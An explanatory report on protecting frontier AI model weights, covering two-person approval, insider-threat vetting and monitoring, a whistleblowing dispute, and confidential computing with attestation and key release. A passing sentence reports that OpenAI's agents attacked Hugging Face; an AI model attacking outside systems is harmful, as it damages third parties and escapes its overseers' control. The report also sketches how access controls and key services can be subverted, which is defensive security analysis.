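Two-person approval gives less protection as the group grows. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of hijacking each account, and anyone in the group can approve anyone else's request. With *n* accounts, the chance of hijacking at least two is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

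| People in the group | Chance of hijacking at least one account | Chance of hijacking at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Two-person approval still leaves the attacker with a better than even chance of success in a group of 200 people. In a group of 20, it cuts the risk to about a tenth of what it would be without the rule. If four of the 20 are custodians and one of them has to take part, the attacker's chance falls to about 0.6%.

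These figures are too optimistic, because hijackings are often connected. Colleagues use the same software and receive the same fake emails. In 2026 a single poisoned software package put malware on the devices of two OpenAI employees. Developers can reduce this risk by having the approver use a different kind of device from the requester's, and by showing the full action on the approver's device instead of a summary from the requester's laptop.

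A more ordinary weakness is that most approvals are dull. If the hypothetical developer had 60 requests a day and four approvers, each would handle 15. At ten minutes per request, checking them properly would take each approver two and a half hours a day, and a busy engineer will soon start approving requests after a glance. The signs in the log would be approvals within seconds, almost no refusals, and pairs of colleagues who always approve each other. The security team can test for this by submitting requests that an attentive approver should reject. Reducing the number of requests is a better remedy, which is another reason to move routine work to hardened interfaces.

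Approvers probably do favours for friends more often than they collude in theft. Prosecutors said a colleague of Linwei Ding's scanned his badge for him at Google, and someone willing to do that might also approve a request for a friend in a hurry. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's suggestion to rotate approval duties, which makes it harder for a thief to know in advance who will be asked. Requiring the approver to come from another team would help for the same reason.

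### Control of the access system

An attacker can bypass the approvers by taking over the system that collects their approvals. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator component could open connections that the rules forbid.

Several of the break-ins that RAND lists went through security systems in this way. In 2022, an attacker who had tricked their way past Uber's login used the stolen credentials to enter the company's security software, and ran code on more machines from there. The same year, the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's suppliers, and gained access to 366 companies. Hackers who attacked Microsoft's Outlook service obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge login tokens for accounts at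 dozens of organisations. Forged tokens are particularly bad for zero trust, because the engine then bases its decision on a false identity.

Changes to the access rules therefore also need two-person approval, from people who don't administer the weights. From SL3 up, RAND wants the company to keep a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the weights' security, and to compare it frequently with what is running. A company that rents its login service should also count the provider's administrators among the people who could reach its weights. A split key limits the damage, because a false login token can't supply the missing half.

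### Old permissions

The policy engine enforces forgotten rules along with current ones. After the hypothetical developer moves its 200 readers to narrower interfaces, some of them may still have read access through an old project group. Their requests would pass every check without reaching an approver, and the log would record them as normal.

A security team can find many unneeded permissions by comparing the list of people who may read the weights with the list of those who have done so in the past three months. Permissions older than their owner's current job deserve suspicion, as do the accounts of people who have left and temporary permissions that renew automatically. If permissions expire unless somebody renews them, forgetting to renew one locks a researcher out for a morning, which is less harmful than leaving unneeded access in place for years because nobody remembered to revoke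 it.

### Misuse of a permitted action

Even a perfectly run system of this kind can't stop an authorised person from misusing an action that the rules allow. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human resources employee's valid credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database. They expect zero trust to keep that person out of everything else and to detect unusual patterns of access.

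The equivalent at the invented developer is a researcher who fills an approved output quota with pieces of the weights. The researcher's identity is real, the device is healthy, and a colleague has approved an experiment that really is taking place. Neither the engine nor the colleague can detect the researcher's intentions, so the size of the quota determines how much the researcher can steal.

Ding's case at Google shows how ordinary such misuse can look. His job gave him access to confidential files about the company's data centres, so a permission check would not have stopped him from opening them. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 500 files in just under a year, or about ten a week. By volume alone, that would be hard to distinguish from an engineer's normal work.

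## Vetting and monitoring the people who have access

Access controls can't detect whether an authorised engineer is honest, so a developer also has to vet people before giving them access to the weights and watch for signs that they are no longer trustworthy. Both tasks take more work as more people get access.

### How many people should have access

Some of RAND's experts wanted this number cut to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or infeasible. RAND's SL3 benchmark falls between these positions. It allows up to 100 people with an output quota, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies, or 170 in all if the groups don't overlap.

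The earlier estimate of an 18% chance of theft among 200 people with read access assumed that each had an independent 0.1% chance of stealing the weights. If that is a yearly chance, the risk builds up over time, but it stays much lower in a group of 20.

| People with access | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 2% | 9.5% |

The 0.1% is made up, and nobody knows the real rate. The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds, although a cap on outgoing data might stop one.

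The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because layoffs or a bitter dispute about the company's direction can upset many people at once. Suppose the risk per person is 1% in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine, which gives the same average of 0.1% a year. The yearly chance of a theft then averages about 8.7% with 200 people and 1.8% with 20. Cutting the group from 200 to 20 still helps, but divides the risk by about five instead of nine.

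A foreign intelligence service that once had 200 possible targets could concentrate on the remaining 20, which further weakens the case for a smaller group. If that raised each person's risk tenfold, to 1%, the chance of a theft would be back at 18%. A smaller group therefore protects better against employees who act alone than against a state that knows who has access. But the developer can concentrate its effort too, spending ten times as much on checking and protecting each person. At SL5, RAND includes protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material.

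RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights or to any sensitive system, so the count also has to include people who don't read the weights file. At the hypothetical developer, that might mean screening 100 people (the 20 in the isolated room, the 50 with an output quota and 30 administrators) twice a year, for a total of 200 screenings.

### Running an insider-threat programme

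An insider-threat programme collects signs that a trusted person may be causing harm and decides how to respond. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on puts one senior official in charge, with a team from several disciplines. In their SL5 draft, the programme coordinates information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department.

The mix of departments matters because each sees only part of a person's behaviour. Human resources may know that an engineer is angry about a missed promotion, guards may have noticed weekend visits, and the security team may see that the engineer has used a full output quota three months in a row. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they justify a closer look.

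At SL3, RAND recommends that software flag unusual activity and that people review a sample of all sensitive interactions with the weights. It also recommends telling employees about this monitoring, because knowing may deter them. At SL4, it adds monitoring systems that most employees can't see, so that an insider can't plan around all of them.

Insider-threat programmes also depend on colleagues reporting what they notice. RAND recommends teaching staff what suspicious behaviour looks like and how a recruiter might approach them, then testing whether they report staged approaches. At SL4, it also recommends telling employees how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. The staff who run the insider-threat programme also need monitoring, because they know what the monitoring misses.

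### Suspensions and departures

Thiergart and colleagues call for protective steps, including suspending access, when signs of risk appear. They leave the thresholds to a separate document. The hypothetical developer could suspend access immediately after an unambiguous technical sign, such as an attempt to write the weights to an unapproved location. For weaker signs, such as odd hours or a quarrel with a manager, it could require two unrelated ones and a person's decision before suspending access.

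One technical way to detect misuse may be a honeypot, a trap such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

A suspension should be narrow and easy to reverse. An engineer under suspicion could lose access to the weights while keeping their salary, email and other projects. If a suspension amounts to an accusation, a manager will hesitate to suspend a colleague on thin evidence, which gives a real thief more time.

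The developer should end a departing employee's access when the employee gives notice or learns of their dismissal, not on their last day. It should also disable any machine accounts, keys and AI agents the person created, because these could keep working after the person's own account is disabled. The security team should then review what the person did in the preceding months, because monitoring that starts at resignation can come too late. Ding had uploaded files for about a year and a half before he resigned from Google.

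Thiergart and colleagues propose post-employment restrictions for the people closest to the weights. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so restrictions there would have to be limited to protecting secrets.

### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company would review each position's level every year and whenever its duties change significantly. Outside developers who work on critical components would also get levels.

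| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, with rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Closer | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the person and their references | Closer still | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval |
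| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government gives to applicants for national security positions. The draft's 13-month rescreening interval is longer than the six months RAND sets for SL3, a much lower security level. However, the two screenings may differ in depth, and the draft relies on continuous monitoring between screenings.

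The levels also determine who may enter the hardened areas that contain the SL5 network, including the places where staff use it. Only SenL-5 holders may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 researcher, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them throughout. This makes it harder to keep the top level small. If 100 researchers work on the network every day, the company must either raise most of them to SenL-5 or have existing SenL-5 holders spend their days escorting them.

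### Why a company may need the government's help

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but doubt that they are enough against the most capable states. A company can ask questions, call references and search the records it can legally see, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to learn whether an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign service. Someone may also have prepared a clean record for a planted candidate.

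Suggested ways to involve a government include classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where companies and governments should work together, although the experts it surveyed didn't rank vetting among their top ten priorities.

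Under the UK Government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), a state agency vets people whom contractors sponsor for access to classified material, and the contractors manage them afterwards. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) covers the contractor's share, including screening before the official vetting, continued monitoring and investigations. This division makes sense for AI developers too, since the state has better records and the employer sees the person every day. But the British system vets people for access to classified assets, so a developer whose weights aren't classified would need a different legal basis. Thiergart and colleagues want to close that gap.

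For people with direct access to the weights, RAND bases its SL4 measures on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND would add support from counterintelligence agencies if possible.

Official vetting still fails sometimes. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI calls the most damaging spy in its history, was an FBI agent, and Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working in US intelligence. A clearance makes it less likely that a custodian is a spy, but technical limits on what one custodian can do have to protect the weights from any spy who passes vetting.

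### What OpenAI has changed

AI companies publish few details about how they vet and monitor staff, and most of what is public is about OpenAI. By January 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator to analyse unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which guards against leaks of its model weights and other secrets. OpenAI confirmed the cuts to The Information and said it was adapting to a wider set of threats as it grew, according to Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The number of people who left and what replaced them aren't public. The cuts may have weakened monitoring, or OpenAI may have rebuilt the team with different skills.

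Matt Knight, who joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security employee and built its security programme, announced his departure in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026). The transfer of engineers to security work in August was OpenAI's largest reported security change of the year, but its known results are repairs to software flaws, which help more against intruders than against dishonest insiders. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate reorganisation in July that put research and safety under one executive. That change concerned model safety, not the security of the weights.

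### Whether monitoring catches insiders

The evidence on vetting and monitoring is thin. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. NIST's guidance likewise says that some insider crimes often follow lasting disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues.

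That is a reason to make reporting easy, but it also means that nobody noticed such behaviour in most of the cases. The sample contains only people who were caught, so it doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way. Colleagues may also remember odd behaviour more readily after an arrest.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people with access steals the weights in a given year, and 40% of thieves and 2% of honest employees show warning signs. Among 200 people with access, a monitoring programme would flag about four honest employees a year and one thief every 12 or 13 years, so only about 1 flagged person in 50 would be a thief. A warning sign can justify a conversation or a temporary suspension, but on these figures it is far too weak to justify dismissal.

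Monitoring may do more by discouraging theft than by detecting it. RAND says that it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but that at least some forms deter it. It also reports that employees seem to take the rules more seriously after signing a statement about the consequences of a breach. Neither measure is likely to deter an employee if a foreign government is threatening their family.

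Monitoring is also more reliable when it tracks actions instead of motives such as resentment, which is common and which people can hide. Moving 200 gigabytes out of a restricted system is rare and measurable.

### The costs to staff and research

Screening takes little staff time. If each of the hypothetical developer's 200 yearly screenings took ten hours, they would occupy about one full-time employee. Scientists lose more research time when they wait months for clearance or can't look at a model without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access with extra controls during vetting, which would shorten the wait. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

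Researchers also worry that companies will stop sharing ideas internally. Restricting the weights alone needn't cause this, because people can discuss a model freely without being able to copy it. It is harder to protect research methods while still sharing ideas openly. The OpenAI employees who warned that their colleagues could see too much were asking for less openness.

Combining personnel files with computer logs gives an employer a detailed picture of someone's life. NIST acknowledges in its guidance that using these files raises significant privacy concerns, and calls for involving lawyers for that reason. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under the privacy laws of California and Illinois as an unsolved problem. A developer can reduce the intrusion by reserving the closest monitoring for the few people with the highest levels of access, and by recording what they do on restricted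 systems but not what they do at home.

Vetting can also lead to discrimination by nationality. Ding is a Chinese national, and Alfozan, whose case has not reached a verdict, is a Saudi. Two cases can't show how common insider threats are among the many foreign nationals who work in AI, and Hanssen and Montes were Americans. Still, where an employee's relatives live can matter, because a government may be able to threaten them. RAND cites reports that China intimidates people around the world and that Russia has threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers. Asking every employee about foreign ties and pressure addresses that risk more directly than excluding a nationality, and it lets the company offer help to those at risk.

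The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, require US government agencies to treat people fairly and forbid unlawful discrimination. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or who work in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

The sharpest dispute is about whistleblowing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work with an outside AI evaluation organisation, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

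The researchers said that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open discussion of safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

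OpenAI replied that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI gave no details, so neither outsiders nor employees can judge who is right. Employees who don't know what counts as a breach may decide not to speak to an evaluator at all.

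A developer can guard the weights strictly without creating this uncertainty, because nobody needs a copy of them to warn a regulator or the board about a dangerous model. Rules about documents and conversations are different, because a whistleblower may need to share what the company wants to keep secret. The developer could write down in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and have someone outside the management chain review any dismissal over a disclosure.

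## How confidential computing protects weights while they are in use

A developer can vet its own engineers, but not the staff of the cloud company that runs its serving machines. Some of those staff control computers that hold the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the service runs. Confidential computing aims to let them operate a machine without being able to read the data it is processing.

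### What the person who runs a machine can read

Cloud companies usually divide one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The software that does this, called a hypervisor, assigns each virtual machine its part of the server's memory, so on an ordinary server it can read all of that memory too. According to *Security Model*, documentation for a product from the Canadian AI company Cohere, whoever supplies the infrastructure can read anything in the host's memory unless confidential computing prevents it.

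At one of the invented developer's serving sites, a cloud employee could copy the weights from memory through the hypervisor. An administrator at the developer could log in to the virtual machine and read them from inside, and an intruder could do either with a hijacked account. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo described attackers who wait inside a system until it decrypts the data. He said in 2024 that the vast majority of systems were still exposed to this kind of attack.

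Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, would remove the need to decrypt the weights. But it slows the work enormously, and Nevo said it didn't yet work with large networks. Confidential computing is more practical because the machine still decrypts the weights, but only in a place that its operators can't look into.

### The parts of the system

Confidential computing protects weights in use by keeping them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor or accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes three properties of a TEE. Even the operating system's kernel can't read its memory. Debugging tools, which could pause the program or trace what it does, don't work inside it. The hardware can produce signed proof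 of which code the TEE is running.

On cloud processors, a TEE often covers a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor never receives, so a cloud employee who copies the memory gets encrypted data.

Encrypting memory wouldn't help if the cloud employee could replace the developer's program with one that sends the weights elsewhere, so the developer needs to verify remotely exactly which program is running. This depends on a hardware root of trust, which usually includes a secret signing key inside the chip. Software can have the chip sign a statement but can't read the key. The manufacturer issues certificates that let anyone check the signature.

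The machine also records what it starts. Before each piece of software runs, from the first start-up code to the serving program, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. It then mixes the fingerprint into a protected register *R*:

new *R* = *H*(old *R* ‖ *H*(software))

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every recorded piece of software and the order in which they were recorded. The machine records the operating system's fingerprint before running it, so a tampered operating system can't remove its fingerprint from the record. Engineers call this process measured boot and call the recorded values measurements.

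Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains these measurements and settings such as whether debugging is off. The last part is key release, in which a key service hands over the decryption key only after checking the attestation. The key therefore goes only to a particular program on a genuine chip, and neither an engineer's password nor control of the machine is enough to get it.

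### Loading the weights, from start-up to the first answer

Suppose the invented developer starts a serving machine rented from a cloud company. It has encrypted the 2-terabyte weight file with a data key, and encrypted the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. With this method, called envelope encryption, the key service has to handle only a short key, not the whole file.

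1. The cloud company's software starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures each piece of software as it loads.
2. The serving program checks an attestation from each accelerator and sets up an encrypted connection to it.
3. The program downloads the encrypted weight file and the encrypted data key from storage.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays inside the TEE, and the hardware includes the public key in the attestation it signs.
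5. The program sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service. The key service checks the signature, compares the measurements with a list of approved programs and confirms that debugging is off.
6. The key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program inside the TEE can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerators over the encrypted connections and answers its first customer.

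The temporary public key has to be part of the signed attestation because all the program's traffic passes through software that the cloud company controls. If the public key were sent separately, someone at the company could swap it for their own and receive the data key.

| Stage | Administrator at the developer | Cloud employee | Intruder with a researcher's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
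| Start-up (steps 1 and 2) | The program's code, which contains no secrets | The same code; replacing it would change the measurements | The code, if the account can read it |
| Download (step 3) | The encrypted file | The encrypted file | The encrypted file, if the account can open storage |
| Key release (steps 4 to 6) | A log entry, and perhaps the list of approved programs | Encrypted messages | Nothing |
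| Running (step 7) | Speed, errors and workload | Scrambled memory, power use and the amount of traffic | Answers to prompts |

The table assumes that everything works as designed, although researchers have broken some of these protections.

Anyone who can edit the list of approved programs can add a program that prints the weights, and the key service will then release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service. The thief finds the encrypted weights, identifies their key, changes the key's access policy and decrypts the file without touching the TEE. Changes to the list therefore need two-person approval at least as much as changes to the serving program do.

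Many developers would find the cloud company's own key service the most convenient, since it may already be able to check attestations. But the cloud company could then bypass the rules and use the key itself. A developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine elsewhere, but the developer must then build that service securely, check the attestations correctly and protect the connection between the two sites.

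Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit a research cluster that starts once a month, but it would be harder for a public service that adds machines whenever demand rises, because the connection would have to open automatically at any hour.

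### Joining a processor to its accelerators

A processor's TEE doesn't automatically cover the accelerators, which are separate devices that do most of the computation with the weights. If an accelerator has no TEE of its own, a developer can attach it to the processor's TEE and use hardware to block other programs from accessing it. The weights then travel between the processor and the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not completely secure.

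Using an accelerator with its own TEE is safer. In the strictest design, the accelerator obtains the key itself, and the processor only passes along data it can't read. In the more common design, used in the walk-through above, the processor's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the developer has to trust both TEEs and the connection between them.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of AI accelerators. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, it gave selected customers early access on the H100 in July 2023 and announced general access in April 2024. In confidential mode, an H100 sets aside a protected region of its memory. Hardware firewalls stop the processor and neighbouring accelerators from reading that region, so the H100 can work on unencrypted weights there at full speed.

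The processor and accelerator exchange data through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory where one writes encrypted data and the other reads it. Every transfer therefore requires extra copying and encryption. An NVIDIA white paper also describes a direct connection with encryption built into the link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the hardware and driver support for this was not yet shipping on the system tested.

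Large models also need protected links between accelerators. These links mostly carry intermediate results, but they may also carry weights if one accelerator passes its copy to another. The protection on NVIDIA's link, NVLink, has changed with each generation.

| NVIDIA generation | Largest group in one protected system | NVLink traffic within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 accelerators and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
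| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 accelerators | Encrypted by the hardware |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 accelerators and 36 processors | Encrypted by the hardware |

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in Hopper's eight-accelerator mode to improve performance. The attestation covers the switches as well as the accelerators, so a developer can check that the group contains only genuine parts in the right mode. Someone who could physically tap a link would still find unencrypted traffic. Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt it at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

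The invented developer's model shows why the size of the group matters. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold 1,464 gigabytes, which is too little for the 2-terabyte model but enough for the 4-bit version. To run the full model on B200s, the developer would have to split it between two machines. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the usual fast route between accelerators in different machines, so the data must go through both machines' processors instead. They didn't measure how much time this adds.

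NVIDIA's Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, could hold the whole model inside one protected system. VentureBeat described it as the first to extend confidential computing across an entire rack of processors, accelerators and links.

### A program that can only give answers

A TEE protects any program that runs inside it, including a harmful one. For example, an engineer might add a feature that saves a piece of memory to an outside log whenever the serving program crashes. If the developer approves that version, the attestation will be valid and the key service will release the key. Anyone who can make the program crash repeatedly could then collect the weights from the log.

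The program should therefore be small enough for people to check and have as few ways as possible to send data out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a loader that decrypts a model, runs it and returns the output. The loader contains no secrets of its own, since anyone might reverse-engineer it, and it can communicate with the outside only through one defined channel. It can run different models, so a developer may not need to change it often.

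Reviewing the source code is not enough, because the finished program might differ from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same file. The developer and the cloud company can each build the program and compare the results. If the files are identical, neither has secretly added anything, although both could still have used the same compromised tool. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, researchers showed that a set of tools for building Intel TEE programs came over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them with tools that inserted malicious code into every program they built.

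The software that serves large models makes this hard. It relies on a long chain of outside packages, and Nevo noted that the documentation for some widely used machine-learning tools warns against using them in a secure environment. Protecting a whole virtual machine also puts an operating system, and any flaws in it, inside the TEE. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on this kind of TEE, so a developer who uses it has far more code to review than a small loader would contain.

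If the hypothetical developer changed its serving program every week, it would have to review and sign 52 versions a year, with two people approving each one. It would also have to remove old versions from the approved list when someone found flaws in them. Most of the work of confidential computing may therefore come after the developer buys the hardware.

Error messages, performance records and crash reports also need limits, because each can contain data from memory. These limits make faults harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's usual tool for studying how programs run on its accelerators turns off much of its tracing in confidential mode. Engineers can reproduce some faults on a machine with random weights, but not faults that appear only with the real ones.

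### What RAND requires at SL4

RAND first calls for confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, and qualifies the requirement with "when available". It also sets conditions for how a developer uses the technology:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on accelerators did not yet have this.
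- The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must exist nowhere else.
- The TEE must run only signed code that the developer has specified and audited in advance. That code may output the model's response, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

The loading process described above doesn't meet the condition about keys, because a separate key service holds the master key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a developer at SL4 or SL5 effectively has to run the key service inside the TEE. There is then no outside key service whose rules an administrator could edit.

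Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one has to hold the key in encrypted memory and keep running. If the power failed, the key would be lost and the copy of the weights encrypted with it would become unreadable. The hypothetical developer could replace that copy only if it had another in a different TEE that had not failed at the same time.

If training takes place on ordinary machines, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before they enter the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing those machines as well as possible and destroying that copy immediately after encryption, or training inside a TEE as well. With the second option, even the developer's own staff would never have a readable copy.

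Three of the invented developer's six copies serve customers, and confidential computing suits these best because they run the same program all day. The two copies in central storage need only encryption as long as nobody runs them. The research copy is harder to protect because its users want to try new code, while the TEE's protection depends on running only code that someone has already reviewed. *AI Security Priorities* notes that current efforts focus mainly on serving models, although training handles equally sensitive data.

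### How much it slows a model down

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, confidential computing can reduce speed very little when a developer sets it up well, but it can also waste more than a third of a machine's capacity. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput (tokens produced per second) on H100 accelerators. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together and gave the model longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200.

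*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compares two sizes of model. Confidential mode reduced throughput by a fairly stable amount, but the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than in normal mode. A developer that plans capacity from the average slowdown alone might therefore run short at busy times.

Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed figures for Blackwell. They ran each test twice on the same machine with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. The table shows some of their results. SGLang is a popular program for serving models.

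| Accelerators | Model and work | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% less output |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B on SGLang with fixes for confidential mode | Typically 1.2% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less output |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less output |
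| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| 8 | Training a 41-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | Each step takes 13% longer |
| 8 | Training the same model at 8 bits | Each step takes 24% longer |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the accelerators do their arithmetic at nearly full speed. Each time the processor gives an accelerator an instruction, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. One common serving program gave about 185 instructions per step of text generation, which lengthened a 4.51-millisecond step by 2.28 milliseconds, or about half. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In a simplified test, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the processor sent instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

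The large loss on standard SGLang has a related cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the accelerator starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the accelerator had to wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which almost eliminated the delay.

Encryption between accelerators is harder to avoid. It reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10 to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and made small messages take about four times as long. This is noticeably worse than "close to full speed", but it affects users only when accelerators spend much of their time exchanging data. They do so most while processing a prompt, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. Training slows down more because accelerators exchange data constantly.

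These results deserve some caution because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests that it benefits from reporting a small slowdown. NVIDIA, which reports up to 98% of normal performance, also has an interest because it sells the hardware. But Asad and Grunseid also published their unfavorable results and explained what caused them, and academic measurements on the H100 are close to theirs. None of these tests used a model as large as the invented developer's.

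If that developer needed 1,000 accelerators in normal mode, a 3% loss would mean buying about 31 more, and a 35% loss would mean buying about 540 more. A developer that tested only standard software might reasonably decide that confidential computing was too expensive, even though the main problem was the software.

Loading the weights also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to accelerator at 51.6 gigabytes per second in normal mode and 3.5 in confidential mode. If the hypothetical developer split its model across 16 B200s, each would load 125 gigabytes, which would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a machine that then runs for days, but it would matter for a service that keeps swapping models in and out.

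### Why security experts favour it

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, though they disagreed about many other measures. In his 2024 interview, Nevo described a "shocking consensus" in its favour across the industry. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

Experts still rated confidential computing highly two years later. For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible areas of work at a workshop. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do.

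Confidential computing didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflected how difficult the work would be and how much others were already doing. The experts may have thought it hard to put into practice, or that chip makers and cloud companies were already making progress, so the low score isn't evidence that they doubted its benefits.

The two studies are not fully independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both, and Lahav co-founded Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which wrote the design paper with Anthropic. But the support for confidential computing came from the experts they consulted, and there is good reason for it, because confidential computing addresses a weakness that stronger logins and vetting can't fix.

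Confidential computing may also help developers win customers. Hospitals, banks and governments want assurance that an AI company's staff can't read their data, and a TEE can hide prompts as well as weights. *AI Security Priorities* reports that some customers already require this kind of protection. A developer that installs it for them has much of the equipment it needs to protect its weights, but must still design the key release and the serving program to do so.

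### Announced plans and working systems

OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for its highest-risk models, according to *AI Security Priorities*. When Anthropic published the design paper in 2025, it said it was "researching and building" such a system and named the security of its weights as a main reason. These statements show that the three developers take the idea seriously, but not that any of them runs its best model this way for the public.

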